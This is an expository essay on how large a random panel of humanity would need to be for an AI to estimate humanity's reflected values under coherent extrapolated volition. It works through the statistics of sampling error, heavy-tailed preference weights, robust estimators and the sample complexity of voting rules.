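# Sample size and sampling error when idealized deliberation runs on a random subset of humanity

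## What a sample of humanity is meant to estimate

Idealized deliberation is reflection and discussion by people with more knowledge, more time and clearer heads than anyone has now. A person's reflected values are what that person would value at the end of it. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that the builders of a very powerful AI system should aim it at what humanity would conclude after such deliberation, because today's opinions, including the builders' own, may be badly wrong.

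Humanity has about eight billion members, and modelling how each of them would reflect may take too many resources. A random sample might stand in for the whole, as a poll of a thousand people does for an electorate. The people in the sample form a panel, whether they deliberate in person or a computer simulates them, and the output of their deliberation is the panel's verdict. The verdict could be a number, a choice among options or a whole set of values. How many people the panel needs depends on what its verdict has to approximate, which the proposals specify less precisely than a pollster would need.

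### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) offered in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as what an AI should try to carry out. In the paper's starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but in a clear sense he wants B, and that second kind of wanting is his volition. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want after certain improvements.

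The definition combines several improvements. Fred's diamond illustrates the clause "knew more". The clause "thought faster" covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week of thought. Another clause covers people's wishes about their own character. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that hope would grow stronger over the years, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. When a reader asked what this means in practice, Yudkowsky described giving a mind new knowledge, letting it think for a year, and looking at its opinions after fifty years of growing up. The AI would try to predict the result without running the experiment.

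The last improvement, that people "had grown up farther together", is the one that complicates sampling. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People influence each other, and some of that influence makes them kinder, so a prediction that left it out would be less accurate and less attractive. The definition therefore includes other people both as fellow voters and as influences on each voter.

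Extrapolating what a person would want can run into two problems, spread and muddle. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction; for example, you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. A third quantity, *distance*, measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. *Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle on the matter and no strong disagreement against it.

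Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled one held by 10%. He also wanted the AI to need wide agreement before steering the world towards one specific future, but much less before steering it away from one. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, also weights preferences by strength. In its example, most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. Where people's wishes don't cohere, as they presumably wouldn't over pizza toppings, the AI should leave the matter alone.

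None of this specifies a formula. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky took back part of it and said the rules about coherence might belong in a finished system more than in the starting procedure. The starting procedure was meant to find out what procedure humanity would want in its place. Its output would be an institutional design, which is much harder to average than a percentage.

How much sampling error matters depends on the rule for combining people's views. Arbital discusses one candidate, Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which representatives of rival views bargain, each using its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. A note from 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in a version where a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is a hundred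 times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99% would then give up almost anything to avoid the lottery. The note concludes that nobody should start from that fallback. A random panel of 100 would contain nobody from this 1% about 37% of the time and two or more of them about 26% of the time, so under such a rule the outcome would depend on who was drawn. If the rule were a plain average of mild opinions, the same variation would barely change the result.

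### Where the idea of sampling comes from

The idea came up on LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed CEV at length. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, posted there in October 2011 by the pseudonymous Phlebas (2011), listed four ways to run the procedure: on all humans at once, on each human separately, on one human, or on a limited group. Phlebas considered one human too risky, because that person might be a psychopath, but in a larger group "the law of large numbers applies and the risk diminishes". Scanning seven billion brains might be unaffordable even if every other technical problem were solved, and some people would refuse. Phlebas therefore favoured a group, and suggested the winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes.

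Several commenters preferred random selection. One wrote that a lottery would deal with most of the practical worries, and that a group of similar people "with unusually large egos" could go seriously wrong. Another listed a random sample as an option, alongside volunteers. Phlebas proposed limiting the lottery to people who wished to take part, or mixing laureates with people picked by lot.

In 2012 another forum member suggested extrapolating from a random subset of humanity "at least initially", for the narrower reason of saving computation. Modelling one mind might take about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, perhaps less with short cuts. At that rate, today's eight billion people would need 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, while a panel of 10,000 would need 10<sup>21</sup>, which is 800,000 times less. The first draft, posted as a comment, mentioned no drawback, but the full post added that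 the AI would get a poorer estimate of humanity's utility function, the numerical scale on which humanity would rank possible outcomes.

### Sampling error and bias

"Poorer" can mean two different things, and an ordinary survey shows both. Suppose a town wants to know what share of its 50,000 adults would use the library on Sundays, and the true answer is 60%. A clerk picks 400 names at random from the town register, reaches all of them, and gets 57%. The three-point difference is sampling error, which depends on who happened to be picked. Another draw might give 62%, and another 59%.

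The standard error measures how widely such results vary from sample to sample. It is their standard deviation, here about 2.4 percentage points. For the average of n independently drawn people, it equals σ/√n, where σ² is the between-person variance, a measure of how much people differ from each other. Drawing four times as many people would therefore halve the standard error.

The clerk does not know the true answer and so has to report a range. A range of two standard errors (roughly five points) on either side of the result will contain the true answer in about 95 of every 100 draws, which makes the confidence level about 95%. To reach 99%, the clerk must either widen the range to about 2.6 standard errors each way or keep the same range and ask more people.

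If the clerk instead questions people at the library door on a Tuesday morning, they will be people who already like the library, and 80% of them will say yes. The extra twenty points are bias, a systematic error that remains however many people the clerk questions. Asking 4,000 visitors would reduce the scatter but not the bias, so the clerk would report a narrow range around the wrong number.

By the law of large numbers, the average of many random draws approaches the average of the group they come from, which for a panel of Nobel laureates is Nobel laureates rather than humanity. Phlebas was right that adding members dilutes a single psychopath, but no number of laureates brings the result closer to humanity's average if laureates' reflected values differ from other people's. A lottery among volunteers has the same problem to a lesser degree. Phlebas could reply that laureates might have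 better values to begin with. That may be so, but it is a reason to choose a different target, not to think a small group estimates humanity's average well.

Applying the library survey to reflected values requires the large assumption that someone can find out what each panel member would value after reflection about as reliably as the clerk can write down a yes or a no. Yudkowsky used survey-like language when he wrote that an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of the population agreeing with some proposition. He thought a planet's shared wishes might be easier to predict than any one person's. This is plausible where the errors about individuals are independent, because they then partly cancel, but an error that the model makes about everybody does not cancel. In the same answer, he worried that a ban on simulations detailed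 enough to be conscious might create "systematic biases" in the extrapolation, which a larger panel would not reduce. His 99% also has a broader meaning than the clerk's 95%. It is a degree of belief about the gap between an approximate model of humanity and a perfect one, and sampling error is only one possible source of that gap.

### How fast the error falls

The 2012 post drew a short exchange that is one of the few discussions of how sampling error in CEV depends on the number of people. A commenter writing as Manfred argued that the AI need not simulate everyone, because CEV refers to an abstract algorithm and individual brains are only evidence about what that algorithm is. As in random sampling, the standard deviation of the estimate falls as one over the square root of the number of people examined.

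Another commenter found this too optimistic. The square-root rule holds when the thing to be learned has a fixed and limited size, like a percentage or a list of ten numbers. Nobody has set a limit in advance on the size of the algorithm behind human values, so the AI faces what statisticians call nonparametric inference, where the description may keep growing as data come in. Errors then usually shrink more slowly. In some cases the usual methods are inconsistent, meaning their estimates do not converge on the truth even with unlimited data.

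Manfred conceded that a standard deviation makes little sense when the answer is an algorithm, and that there might be no final answer to converge on, since adding another special case could perhaps always please people a bit more. But Manfred still thought the *properties* of the output should converge, or else something is wrong. Manfred expected the traits that all humans share to show up almost at once, with individual differences as small corrections to a big common model, but had no idea what rate of convergence that would give.

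This retreat seems to me the most useful thing in the thread.

It replaces a question about a whole algorithm with questions about particular features of the result, such as whether most people would accept a given rule. The library clerk's arithmetic can apply to those questions.

Someone else then pointed out that the AI only has to infer what the extrapolation would return. Even an AI no smarter than a human could work out that humanity would not want it to kill everyone for raw materials. The sceptic then changed sides and decided that Manfred had been too *pessimistic*. The sceptic reasoned that if errors fall slowly as the sample grows, a larger sample brings little improvement, and if the method is inconsistent, it may bring none. Looking at just a few people therefore loses little.

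The reversal conflates the gain from an extra person with the error that remains. Suppose the error is 1 with data from one person. With data from n people, the error falls to 1/√n in a fast case and 1/n<sup>1/10</sup> in a slow case, where the slow rate is chosen only for illustration.

| People examined | Error, fast case | Error, slow case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
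| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

With 100 people, the slow case still has nearly two thirds of its original error. Doubling the sample removes about 7% of the remaining error in the slow case and 29% in the fast case, so the commenter was right that the gains are proportionally small. Halving the error takes 1,024 times as many people in the slow case and four times as many in the fast case. In absolute terms, even the claim about small gains fails here, because going from 100 people to 10,000 removes 0.23 in the slow case and only 0.09 in the fast case, which had little error left to remove. With these two curves, each extra person reduces the error more in the slow case from about the 56th person on.

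If adding people to the sample is expensive and adds little information, it can be sensible to stop early and spend the money on something else, such as better models of the people already in the sample. But this doesn't show that the verdict is close to the right one. The extreme case is an inconsistent method, where a small sample does as well as a large one because both may be far off.

Both Manfred and the sceptic also treated each brain as a noisy reading of one underlying algorithm, so that disagreement between people is noise. If CEV instead combines what billions of different people would want, disagreement is part of the quantity being estimated. The population is then finite, and extrapolating all eight billion people would reduce the sampling error to zero, however complicated their values are. The worry about never converging applies to the search for a general algorithm behind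 the data. Whether people's values would agree after reflection is a separate question, and the answer greatly affects the required sample size.

### Two targets

Even with all of humanity in the calculation, there are two different things it could compute.

(a) In **separate extrapolation**, the AI extrapolates each person alone and then combines the results by averaging, voting or some rule that takes strength of feeling into account.

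(b) **Joint deliberation.** The AI works out and uses the conclusion everyone would reach by deliberating together, arguing with and learning from each other.

Under (a), a woman in Lagos has the same reflected values whether or not the lottery picks her, and whoever else it picks. Each panel member is a fixed data point, as in the library survey, so standard sampling theory applies once there is a rule for combining people's reflected values and a way to find out what those values are. Under (b), her reflected values depend on whom she meets, and she would meet different people on a panel of 100 than in a body of eight billion. Treating the panel's verdict as an estimate of the one the larger body would reach therefore requires assuming that small groups reach the same conclusions as large ones, and random selection does not justify that assumption.

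An argument might occur to only one person in a thousand but convince everyone who heard it. In a deliberation among all of humanity, it would spread and change the verdict. A random panel of 100 has about a 90% chance of including nobody who would think of it. Under (a), that omission barely affects the result, because those people make up only 0.1% of the total, but under (b) it can reverse the result.

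A defender of small panels can fairly reply that the clause about knowing more should already supply the missing argument. Arbital's version supports this reply, since people are to know everything the AI knows and consider all the arguments, and its list of improvements includes nothing like growing up together. If the AI can give each person every relevant consideration, being with other people matters less and (b) moves closer to (a). How much closer depends on whether other people contribute only information, or also affection, pressure and example. Yudkowsky plainly meant more than information, since he wanted the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer.

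Chance also affects the two targets differently. Yudkowsky expected that even one person, given years of education, could turn out differently by chance, and that slightly different histories of Fred would lead to different AI designs. Under (a), chance events affect people separately and tend to cancel in an average. Under (b), one early event, such as a persuasive speech in the first week, can sway the whole group. The same people might then reach a different verdict if they deliberated again from slightly different starting conditions, and the run variance, τ², measures how much the verdicts vary. This variance would remain even if all of humanity took part, so the panel may be trying to match a range of possible verdicts. Yudkowsky accepted this and described the output of the extrapolation as a spread of possibilities.

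His essay is ambiguous between the two. Its definition of coherence refers to agreement between individual volitions, which sounds like (a), while "grown up farther together" and the padded cell belong to (b). When asked how much detail the extrapolation needs, Yudkowsky said that the AI's target is a "population volition" and that he pictured the AI modelling individual minds and their social interaction. He added that rough modelling might be enough for a few emergency measures on which nearly everyone agrees.

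One can read this as a mixture in which the AI extrapolates each person *within* a society that is growing up together, then combines the individual results. The combining step can still use only a sample. But to extrapolate even one panel member correctly, the AI would need some model of everybody that member would have learned from, and sampling was supposed to let it skip those people.

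## Sample size for an average or a single yes-or-no question

The easiest case to calculate is a yes-or-no question under separate extrapolation, with an AI that finds each panel member's reflected answer without error. Both assumptions favour small panels. Estimating the share of humanity that would say yes is then the same problem as the library survey, on a larger scale.

### The square-root law

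If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and p is the share of humanity that would say yes, then a randomly drawn person's answer has an average of p. The answer is 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The between-person variance, σ², is the average squared distance, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of n people's answers has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n gives the panel's average and divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error is the square root of that, σ/√n.

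The lottery makes the draws independent, so people need not think independently. Two sisters may hold the same values for the same reasons, but drawing one does not make the lottery more likely to draw the other. But if the lottery picked whole villages and everyone in a village agreed, 1,000 people from 50 villages would tell the AI no more than 50 people would. Seldin (2025) stresses in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that without independence, an average may never approach the true value, however many observations it includes.

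Since p(1 − p) is largest when opinion splits evenly, σ is at most 0.5, and a planner who knows nothing about p can use 0.5. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is at most 0.98/√n. A panel of 100 therefore estimates the share to within about 10 percentage points, a panel of 1,067 to within 3, a panel of 9,604 to within 1, and a panel of 960,400 to within 0.1.

The same formula works for averages. If the question were what share of the world's resources to reserve for future generations, and people's reflected answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a sample of 171 people would give a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

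In Yudkowsky's example, the precision is 2 points either side of 80% with 99% confidence. If chance in the draw were the only source of doubt, a random sample of about 2,650 people would provide it. That is a small sample, and nearly all the difficulty lies in finding out what each person in it would think.

### Population size

The formula σ/√n omits the population size, N, which matters only because a lottery does not pick the same person twice, so each draw slightly narrows down who is left. The exact standard error is σ/√n multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), the finite population correction. For a range of 3 points each way, a village of 1,000 people needs a panel of 517, the town of 50,000 needs 1,045, and humanity needs 1,067. For humanity's eight billion people, the correction reduces the error by less than one part in ten million.

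*Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) describes the same effect in guarantees that hold for any population. Robert Serfling proved in 1974 that one may replace n in a standard guarantee with n/(1 − (n − 1)/N). For 1,067 people out of eight billion, n becomes 1,067.0001. The improvement is large only when the panel includes most of the population. A panel of four billion would have a standard error only 29% below what the uncorrected formula gives.

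This favours sampling, which reduces computation more as the population grows because the panel stays the same size. But this applies only to figures for humanity as a whole. Estimating the answer to within 3 points in each of 200 countries would require about 1,067 people from each, or some 213,000 in all.

### Getting the majority right

If the AI acts on the majority's answer, an error of 3 points may be harmless or may reverse the verdict, depending on the margin, which is the winning side's lead. If 52% of humanity would say yes and 48% no, the margin is 4 points. The next table shows how often a random panel would put the wrong side ahead, counting half of all ties as errors, and how many people the panel would need to identify the right side with 99% confidence.

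| True majority | Wrong with 100 people | Wrong with 1,000 people | People needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | almost never | 130 |
| 55% | 16% | under 0.1% | 540 |
| 52% | 34% | 10% | 3,400 |
| 51% | 42% | 26% | 13,500 |
| 50.1% | 49% | 47% | 1,350,000 |

For close questions, the number in the last column is about 5.4/m², where m is the margin as a fraction, so halving the margin quadruples the required panel size.

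Choosing people more cleverly does not avoid this. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, show that with two candidates, an algorithm can name the winner with probability at least 1 − δ by inspecting on the order of (1/ε²) × log(1/δ) votes, where ε is the share of votes that would have to change to alter the result. (For a 52–48 split, ε is 0.02, half of the margin.) A matching lower bound applies to every algorithm, including ones that choose whose votes to inspect. Neither bound depends on the number of voters if ε stays the same, but if a single vote could change the winner, the algorithm has to count every vote.

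Large populations can produce votes nearly that close. If reflection left everyone so evenly torn that each person's answer was like a coin toss, the typical gap between yes and no among eight billion people would be about 90,000 votes. To find the winner with 99% confidence, the panel would need about 6.8 billion members, or 84% of humanity.

Sampling enough people to settle a nearly even split seems hard to justify. When all answers count equally and the split is 50.1 to 49.9, picking the wrong side disappoints only 0.2% more of humanity than picking the right one. A panel makes most of its mistakes on close questions like this, where a mistake does little harm. This no longer holds if the people on the losing side care far more than those on the winning side. CEV also requires much more than a bare majority before the AI acts, so the relevant distance there is between the true share and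 whatever threshold of agreement it uses.

### Many questions at once

An AI trying to learn humanity's reflected values has more than one question to answer, since the properties of the output that Manfred settled for may number very many. If a panel gives a 95% range for each question, the true answer will fall outside the range for about one question in twenty. With a million questions, about 50,000 ranges would miss the true answer, and nobody would know which ones.

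Hoeffding's inequality applies however the answers are distributed, as long as they are independent and lie between 0 and 1. With n answers, the probability that their average is off by ε or more is at most 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. The proof that Seldin gives starts from a fact about averages. If the average wealth in a town is 10 coins and nobody is in debt, at most a tenth of the residents can own 100 coins or more. The proof applies this to e<sup>λE</sup>, where E is the error in the panel's total and λ is any positive number. This quantity grows exponentially with E, so if large errors were common, its average would be very large. Because the answers are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one per person, and because each answer lies between 0 and 1, no factor exceeds e<sup>λ²/8</sup>. Choosing the best λ gives a bound of e<sup>−2nε²</sup> for errors in one direction, and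 doubling it covers both.

To extend this to M questions, one uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If δ is the acceptable chance that any answer is off by ε or more, it is enough that

n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, one question needs about 2,050 people. This is nearly twice the earlier figure of 1,067 because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible distribution of answers, while the smaller figure relies on the bell curve. A thousand questions need 5,900 people, a million need 9,700 and a billion need 13,600. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions adds about 1,280 people.

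The sample can be this small because the bound on the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the sample size n. Chebyshev's inequality, an older result that uses only the variance, gives a bound that falls as 1/n. Combined with the union bound, it would require 5.6 billion people to cover the same million questions.

All 9,700 people would have to answer all million questions, which living participants could not do but simulated ones might. The AI must also fix the list of questions before it looks at the sample. Seldin illustrates why with a selector who lets each of many archers shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. With enough bad archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Similarly, suppose an AI tests a million unrelated propositions on 1,000 people, and exactly half of humanity supports each. The most popular proposition in the sample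 will show support of nearly 58%. The usual range of 3 points each way would then exclude the true value of 50%, because the AI chose the proposition for its lucky result. The bound for M questions still holds after this kind of selection, since it covers every question on the list.

The list can be very long. If drafters can include or leave out each of 1,000 clauses, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible charters, and a person's view of a whole charter need not follow from their views on its parts. Yet ln M is only 693, so about 387,000 people would be enough to estimate, to within 3 points, what share of humanity would accept each charter. The bound can also overstate the sample needed. Seldin notes that when the items on a list resemble each other, their errors tend to coincide, and the list's variety matters more than its length.

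Hoeffding's inequality also gives a larger sample than necessary when nearly everyone agrees, because it uses the range of the answers and ignores their variance. Bernstein's inequality, which Bardenet and Maillard extend to sampling without replacement, uses both the range and the variance. Suppose 99% of humanity would say yes to a question and the AI must estimate that share to within 1 point, again with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,400 people, and Bernstein's requires about 980. The variance would be unknown in advance, but Bardenet and Maillard also prove a version that uses an estimate of it from the sample.

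### Strength of preference

These panels are all small because each person gets equal weight. But CEV weights preferences by strength, and Yudkowsky gave no scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The choice of scale can change the required panel size by a factor of a thousand or more.

Suppose the AI multiplies each answer by its strength and averages the results. The sample size required by Hoeffding's bound grows with the square of the range, so if weighted answers run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the requirement for one question rises from 2,050 people to 205,000. This is a worst case, and far fewer people are enough if most strengths are close together. More are needed when a few people carry much of the total weight.

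Suppose one person in 10,000 cares with a strength of 10,000 and everyone else with a strength of 1. These rare people hold half of all the weight, and the true average strength is 2. A random panel of 1,000 would produce the following results.

| Rare people on the panel | Probability | Panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 1 |
| One | 9.0% | 11 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 21 or more |

Over many draws these results average 2, so the method is unbiased, but about nine in ten panels underestimate the average by half and the rest overestimate it by a factor of at least five. A panel without any of the rare people shows no variation, so its estimate would be exactly 1 with a calculated margin of error of zero.

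Sampling can also reverse the verdict. If the rare people have a strength of 20,000 and oppose a plan that everyone else mildly supports, the weighted total is against the plan, but 90.5% of panels would approve it unanimously. For the objectors in Arbital's animal example, a panel of 1,000 would be large enough if they were 1% of humanity, because only about one draw in 23,000 would miss them all, but it would be too small if they were one in 10,000.

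In the original example, where the true average is 2, estimating it to within 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 960,000 people. If the same extra weight were spread over 1% of the population, each with a strength of 100, about 9,300 would be enough.

A better formula for combining the answers cannot make up for a panel that is too small. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) reproduces a proof that compares two populations. In both, almost everyone has the value 0, but a rare few have a large positive value in one population and an equally large negative value in the other. A sample that misses the rare people looks the same in both cases, so any method must return the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong for at least one of them. The only remedies are to draw more people or to find the rare ones another way, such as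 a quick first check of everybody's strength.

### Infinite variance

Strengths might also follow a power law, with no clear line between ordinary and extreme people. Suppose the share of people whose strength exceeds w times the minimum is w<sup>−1.5</sup>. One person in 1,000 would then exceed 100 times the minimum, and the strongest of eight billion people would have about four million times the minimum. In an infinite population, the average strength would be finite (three times the minimum) but the variance would be infinite, so σ/√n would have no meaning.

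Because humanity is finite, the variance across people must be finite too. But a handful of people would largely determine that variance, and a panel of ordinary size would almost certainly include none of them. So in practice, the estimate behaves as if the variance were infinite until the panel includes a large part of the population.

Errors still shrink in this situation, but more slowly. Suppose the average of |X − μ|<sup>q</sup> is finite for some q between 1 and 2, where X is one person's value and μ is the population's average. The best possible error bound then shrinks as n<sup>−(q−1)/q</sup>. For q = 1.5, roughly the case of this power law, halving the error takes eight times as many people instead of four, and for q = 1.1 it takes 2,048 times as many. Lugosi and Mendelson report that no estimator can beat this rate for all such populations.

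### Caps and robust averages

One response is to cap the weights. In the example with one person in 10,000, a cap of 100 means that a sample of fewer than 400 people is enough to estimate the capped average to within 0.1. But the capped average is 1.01 and the true average is 2, so the cap replaces a large sampling error with a bias of about 1.

A cap on weights biases the result if people should have unlimited influence in proportion to how much they care, but it is part of the goal if everyone should have the same total influence. Under the second view, each person might have an equal budget to spread over, say, 1,000 decisions, as in Bostrom's parliamentary model. Nobody could then put more than 1,000 times the average weight on one decision, so the variance could not exceed about 1,000. A panel of 384,000 would estimate the weighted result to within a tenth of the average weight, even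 in the worst case. This is a practical argument for equal budgets, separate from any argument about fairness.

The AI can also keep the weights and change how it averages them. The median-of-means method divides the panel at random into k groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. One extreme person can then distort a single group's average without distorting the median much. Lugosi and Mendelson show that if the variance is finite and k is 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, the error exceeds √(32 ln(1/δ)) standard errors with probability at most δ. Without further assumptions, the best guarantee for the plain average is close to Chebyshev's, which is 1/√δ standard errors.

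At 95% confidence, the plain average has a better guarantee than the median of means, 4.5 standard errors compared with 9.8. The median of means does better when the AI asks many questions and the chance of error on each must be tiny. For a million questions and an overall δ of 0.05, the guarantee is about 4,470 standard errors for the plain average and 23 for the median of means. A modified version in Minsker's *Efficient median of means estimator* (2023) has constants close to the best possible. For infinite variance, *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) gives a bound for the median of means that shrinks at the slower rate n<sup>−(q−1)/q</sup>, and the method doesn't require knowing q.

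The number of groups in these methods depends on the confidence level, so the AI must choose that level in advance. Two analysts who choose different levels could get different verdicts from the same panel. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no single estimator can be near-optimal at widely different confidence levels if all one knows about the population is that its variance is finite.

The method also fails in the case that makes extreme weights worrying. When the panel of 1,000 is split into 24 groups, the number for 95% confidence, hardly any group will contain one of the rare people, so the median will be 1, half the true average, in practically every draw. The guarantee still holds, but only because it allows an error of about 31.

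Robust methods are more useful against false extremes. Lugosi and Mendelson also describe a trimmed average, which uses half of the sample to set upper and lower limits, moves any value in the other half that falls outside them to the nearest limit, and then averages that half. It tolerates some deliberately corrupted data, so it would protect a verdict if an AI misread one panel member's mild dislike as a passion a million times stronger. But it would reduce the influence of a person who really did care that much by just as much, because no one could tell from the number alone whether the AI had read the person correctly.

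## Sample size when the panel chooses among many options

After reflection, humanity would rarely face just one yes-or-no question. A panel might have to choose one constitution from a thousand drafts, or divide resources among fifty purposes. With more options, there are more ways for sampling error to produce a wrong choice. A wrong choice is also harder to define, because the panel may miss humanity's first choice and still pick something nearly as good. Voting theorists have studied both standards. Their results apply to separate extrapolation, which keeps people's preferences fixed.

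### Finding humanity's winner

Bhattacharyya and Dey also studied elections in which N people each rank m options (m no longer stands for the margin). Their method applies the voting rule to randomly drawn ballots. As before, δ is the acceptable chance of naming the wrong winner, and ε is the share of ballots that would have to change to alter the result.

The voting rule can change the winner even when everyone votes. Suppose 40% of people rank three options A, B, C, another 35% rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25% rank them B, C, A. Under plurality, which counts only first choices, A wins. The Borda rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins with an average of 1.25 points. Single transferable vote (STV) eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, passes its ballots to their next choice and repeats. Here it eliminates B, whose ballots pass to C,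 and C beats A by 60% to 40%. The margin ε, the share of ballots that would have to change to alter the winner, is 2.5% under plurality, 5% under STV and 10% under Borda. Since the required sample grows as 1/ε², the Borda winner is the easiest of the three to find here.

The rules also differ in how the number of options affects the required sample size. For plurality, the required number of ballots is of the order (1/ε²) × log(1/δ) however many options there are. Each person has only one first choice, so at most 20 options can have 5% of the vote or more. The other options have small shares, which vary little from draw to draw. In the proof, the total chance of a large error is greatest when a single option has all the votes, so adding unpopular options does not raise that maximum.

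A Borda ballot gives points to nearly every option, so a thousand options can all have middling scores that vary a good deal between draws. The union bound adds up the chances of error for all m options, so the required sample size becomes log(m/δ)/ε². No method avoids the log m factor. Bhattacharyya and Dey construct m populations in which all rankings are almost equally common, except that one option, a different one in each population, appears in the top half slightly more often. Telling these populations apart takes on the order of (log m)/ε² ballots.

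Under STV, a small sampling error can change which option is eliminated first, and that can change every later round. If C had been eliminated before B in the example, B would have won. Any of the 2<sup>m</sup> subsets of the options could be the one left at some stage, so the proof requires accurate first-choice counts within every subset. Errors can also add up across rounds, so each count has to be accurate to about ε/m. The resulting upper bound on the sample size is of order m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε².

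The next table gives numbers of ballots that are guaranteed to be enough for ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, using constants from standard inequalities.

| Rule | 3 options | 10 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2,950 | 2,950 | 2,950 |
| Borda | 3,830 | 4,790 | 5,350 |
| STV | 19,800 | 792,000 | 5.7 million |

The STV figures may be far too high. Bhattacharyya and Dey's only lower bound for STV is the one for two-way votes, and they leave open the gap between it and their upper bound. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, thinks that efficient guarantees for STV probably need some assumption about how people's rankings are distributed. For an arbitrary rule that depends only on how common each ranking is, the general bound is even higher, because it requires estimating the share of each of the m! possible rankings. With ten options, this bound exceeds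 the population of the Earth.

All these figures also require knowing the margin. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) develops ways to estimate it from a sample. The margin may be tiny. Bhattacharyya and Dey cite a result by Lirong Xia that if people's ballots are independent draws from one distribution, the number of ballots that would have to change to change the winner is almost always of the order of either N or √N. A margin of order √N is the near-tie in the coin-toss example, which no practical panel could settle.

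### The cost of a wrong choice

If two constitutions suit humanity almost equally well, it hardly matters which of them the panel picks. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) measures how much worse the panel's choice is than the best one. It treats people and options as points in a metric space, where distances are the same in both directions and a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). The distance between a person and an option represents how badly the option suits that person, and an option's social cost is its total distance from everybody. The panel picks the option with the lowest total distance from its own members. Distortion is the expected social cost of the panel's choice divided by the lowest social cost of any option, for the arrangement of people and options that makes this ratio largest.

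In their example, ten people face three options with social costs of 101, 39 and 49, so the second option is best. A panel of persons 1 and 2 would choose the first option, whose social cost is 2.59 times that of the best, while persons 5 and 8 would choose the second. Of the 45 possible pairs, 17 choose the first option, 18 the second and 10 the third. The expected social cost for a random panel of two is therefore (17 × 101 + 18 × 39 + 10 × 49)/45, or about 64.6, which is 1.66 times that of the best option.

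For larger panels, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that on the order of ε<sup>−2</sup> ln(m/ε) people are enough to keep distortion below 1 + ε, where ε is now the acceptable excess distortion. This number does not depend on the size of the population.

The proof compares the best option, b, with each option a whose cost is more than 1 + ε/2 times b's. Let D be the distance between a and b. By the triangle inequality, each person's preference for b over a is a number between −D and D. The average of these numbers across humanity is at least εD/5. The panel can choose a only if its average differs from humanity's by at least that much, and by Serfling's inequality for draws without replacement, the chance of this shrinks exponentially with nε². Adding up these chances over m options makes the required sample size grow with the logarithm of m.

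Options more than 73 times as costly as the best one need a separate argument, since even a small chance of choosing one could raise the expected cost a lot. A panel can choose such an option only if at least a third of its members are far from b, and less than 6% of humanity is that far from b. The chance of drawing that many falls geometrically as the panel grows.

The theorem gives an explicit panel size, whose main term is (12.5/ε²) × ln(144m/ε). For ten options and an acceptable extra cost of 10%, this is about 12,000 people. A thousand options would require 17,700 and a million options 26,400, while lowering the extra cost to 1% with ten options would require 1.5 million. However, the constant seems to contain an error. The contributions run from −D to D, an interval of length 2D, but the printed calculation uses a length of D. Correcting this multiplies all these figures by four, so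 the 12,000 becomes 48,000, but doesn't change how the bound grows.

Caragiannis and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows in nearly the same way. In their example, one option is at distance 2 − 4ε from everybody. Each of the others is at distance 1 from a random half of humanity and 3 from the other half, which makes it slightly worse overall. With enough of these divisive options, one will probably, by luck, be at distance 1 from clearly more than half of the panel, and the panel will choose it. Any panel of up to ln(m − 1)/(288ε²) people, where m is the number of options, is therefore too small for some arrangement. The theorem applies when m is over ten million and ε is at most 1/30.

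The two bounds are still far apart in absolute terms. With a billion options and an extra cost of 1%, the lower bound rules out panels of up to about 720 people, and the corrected upper bound is 15 million people.

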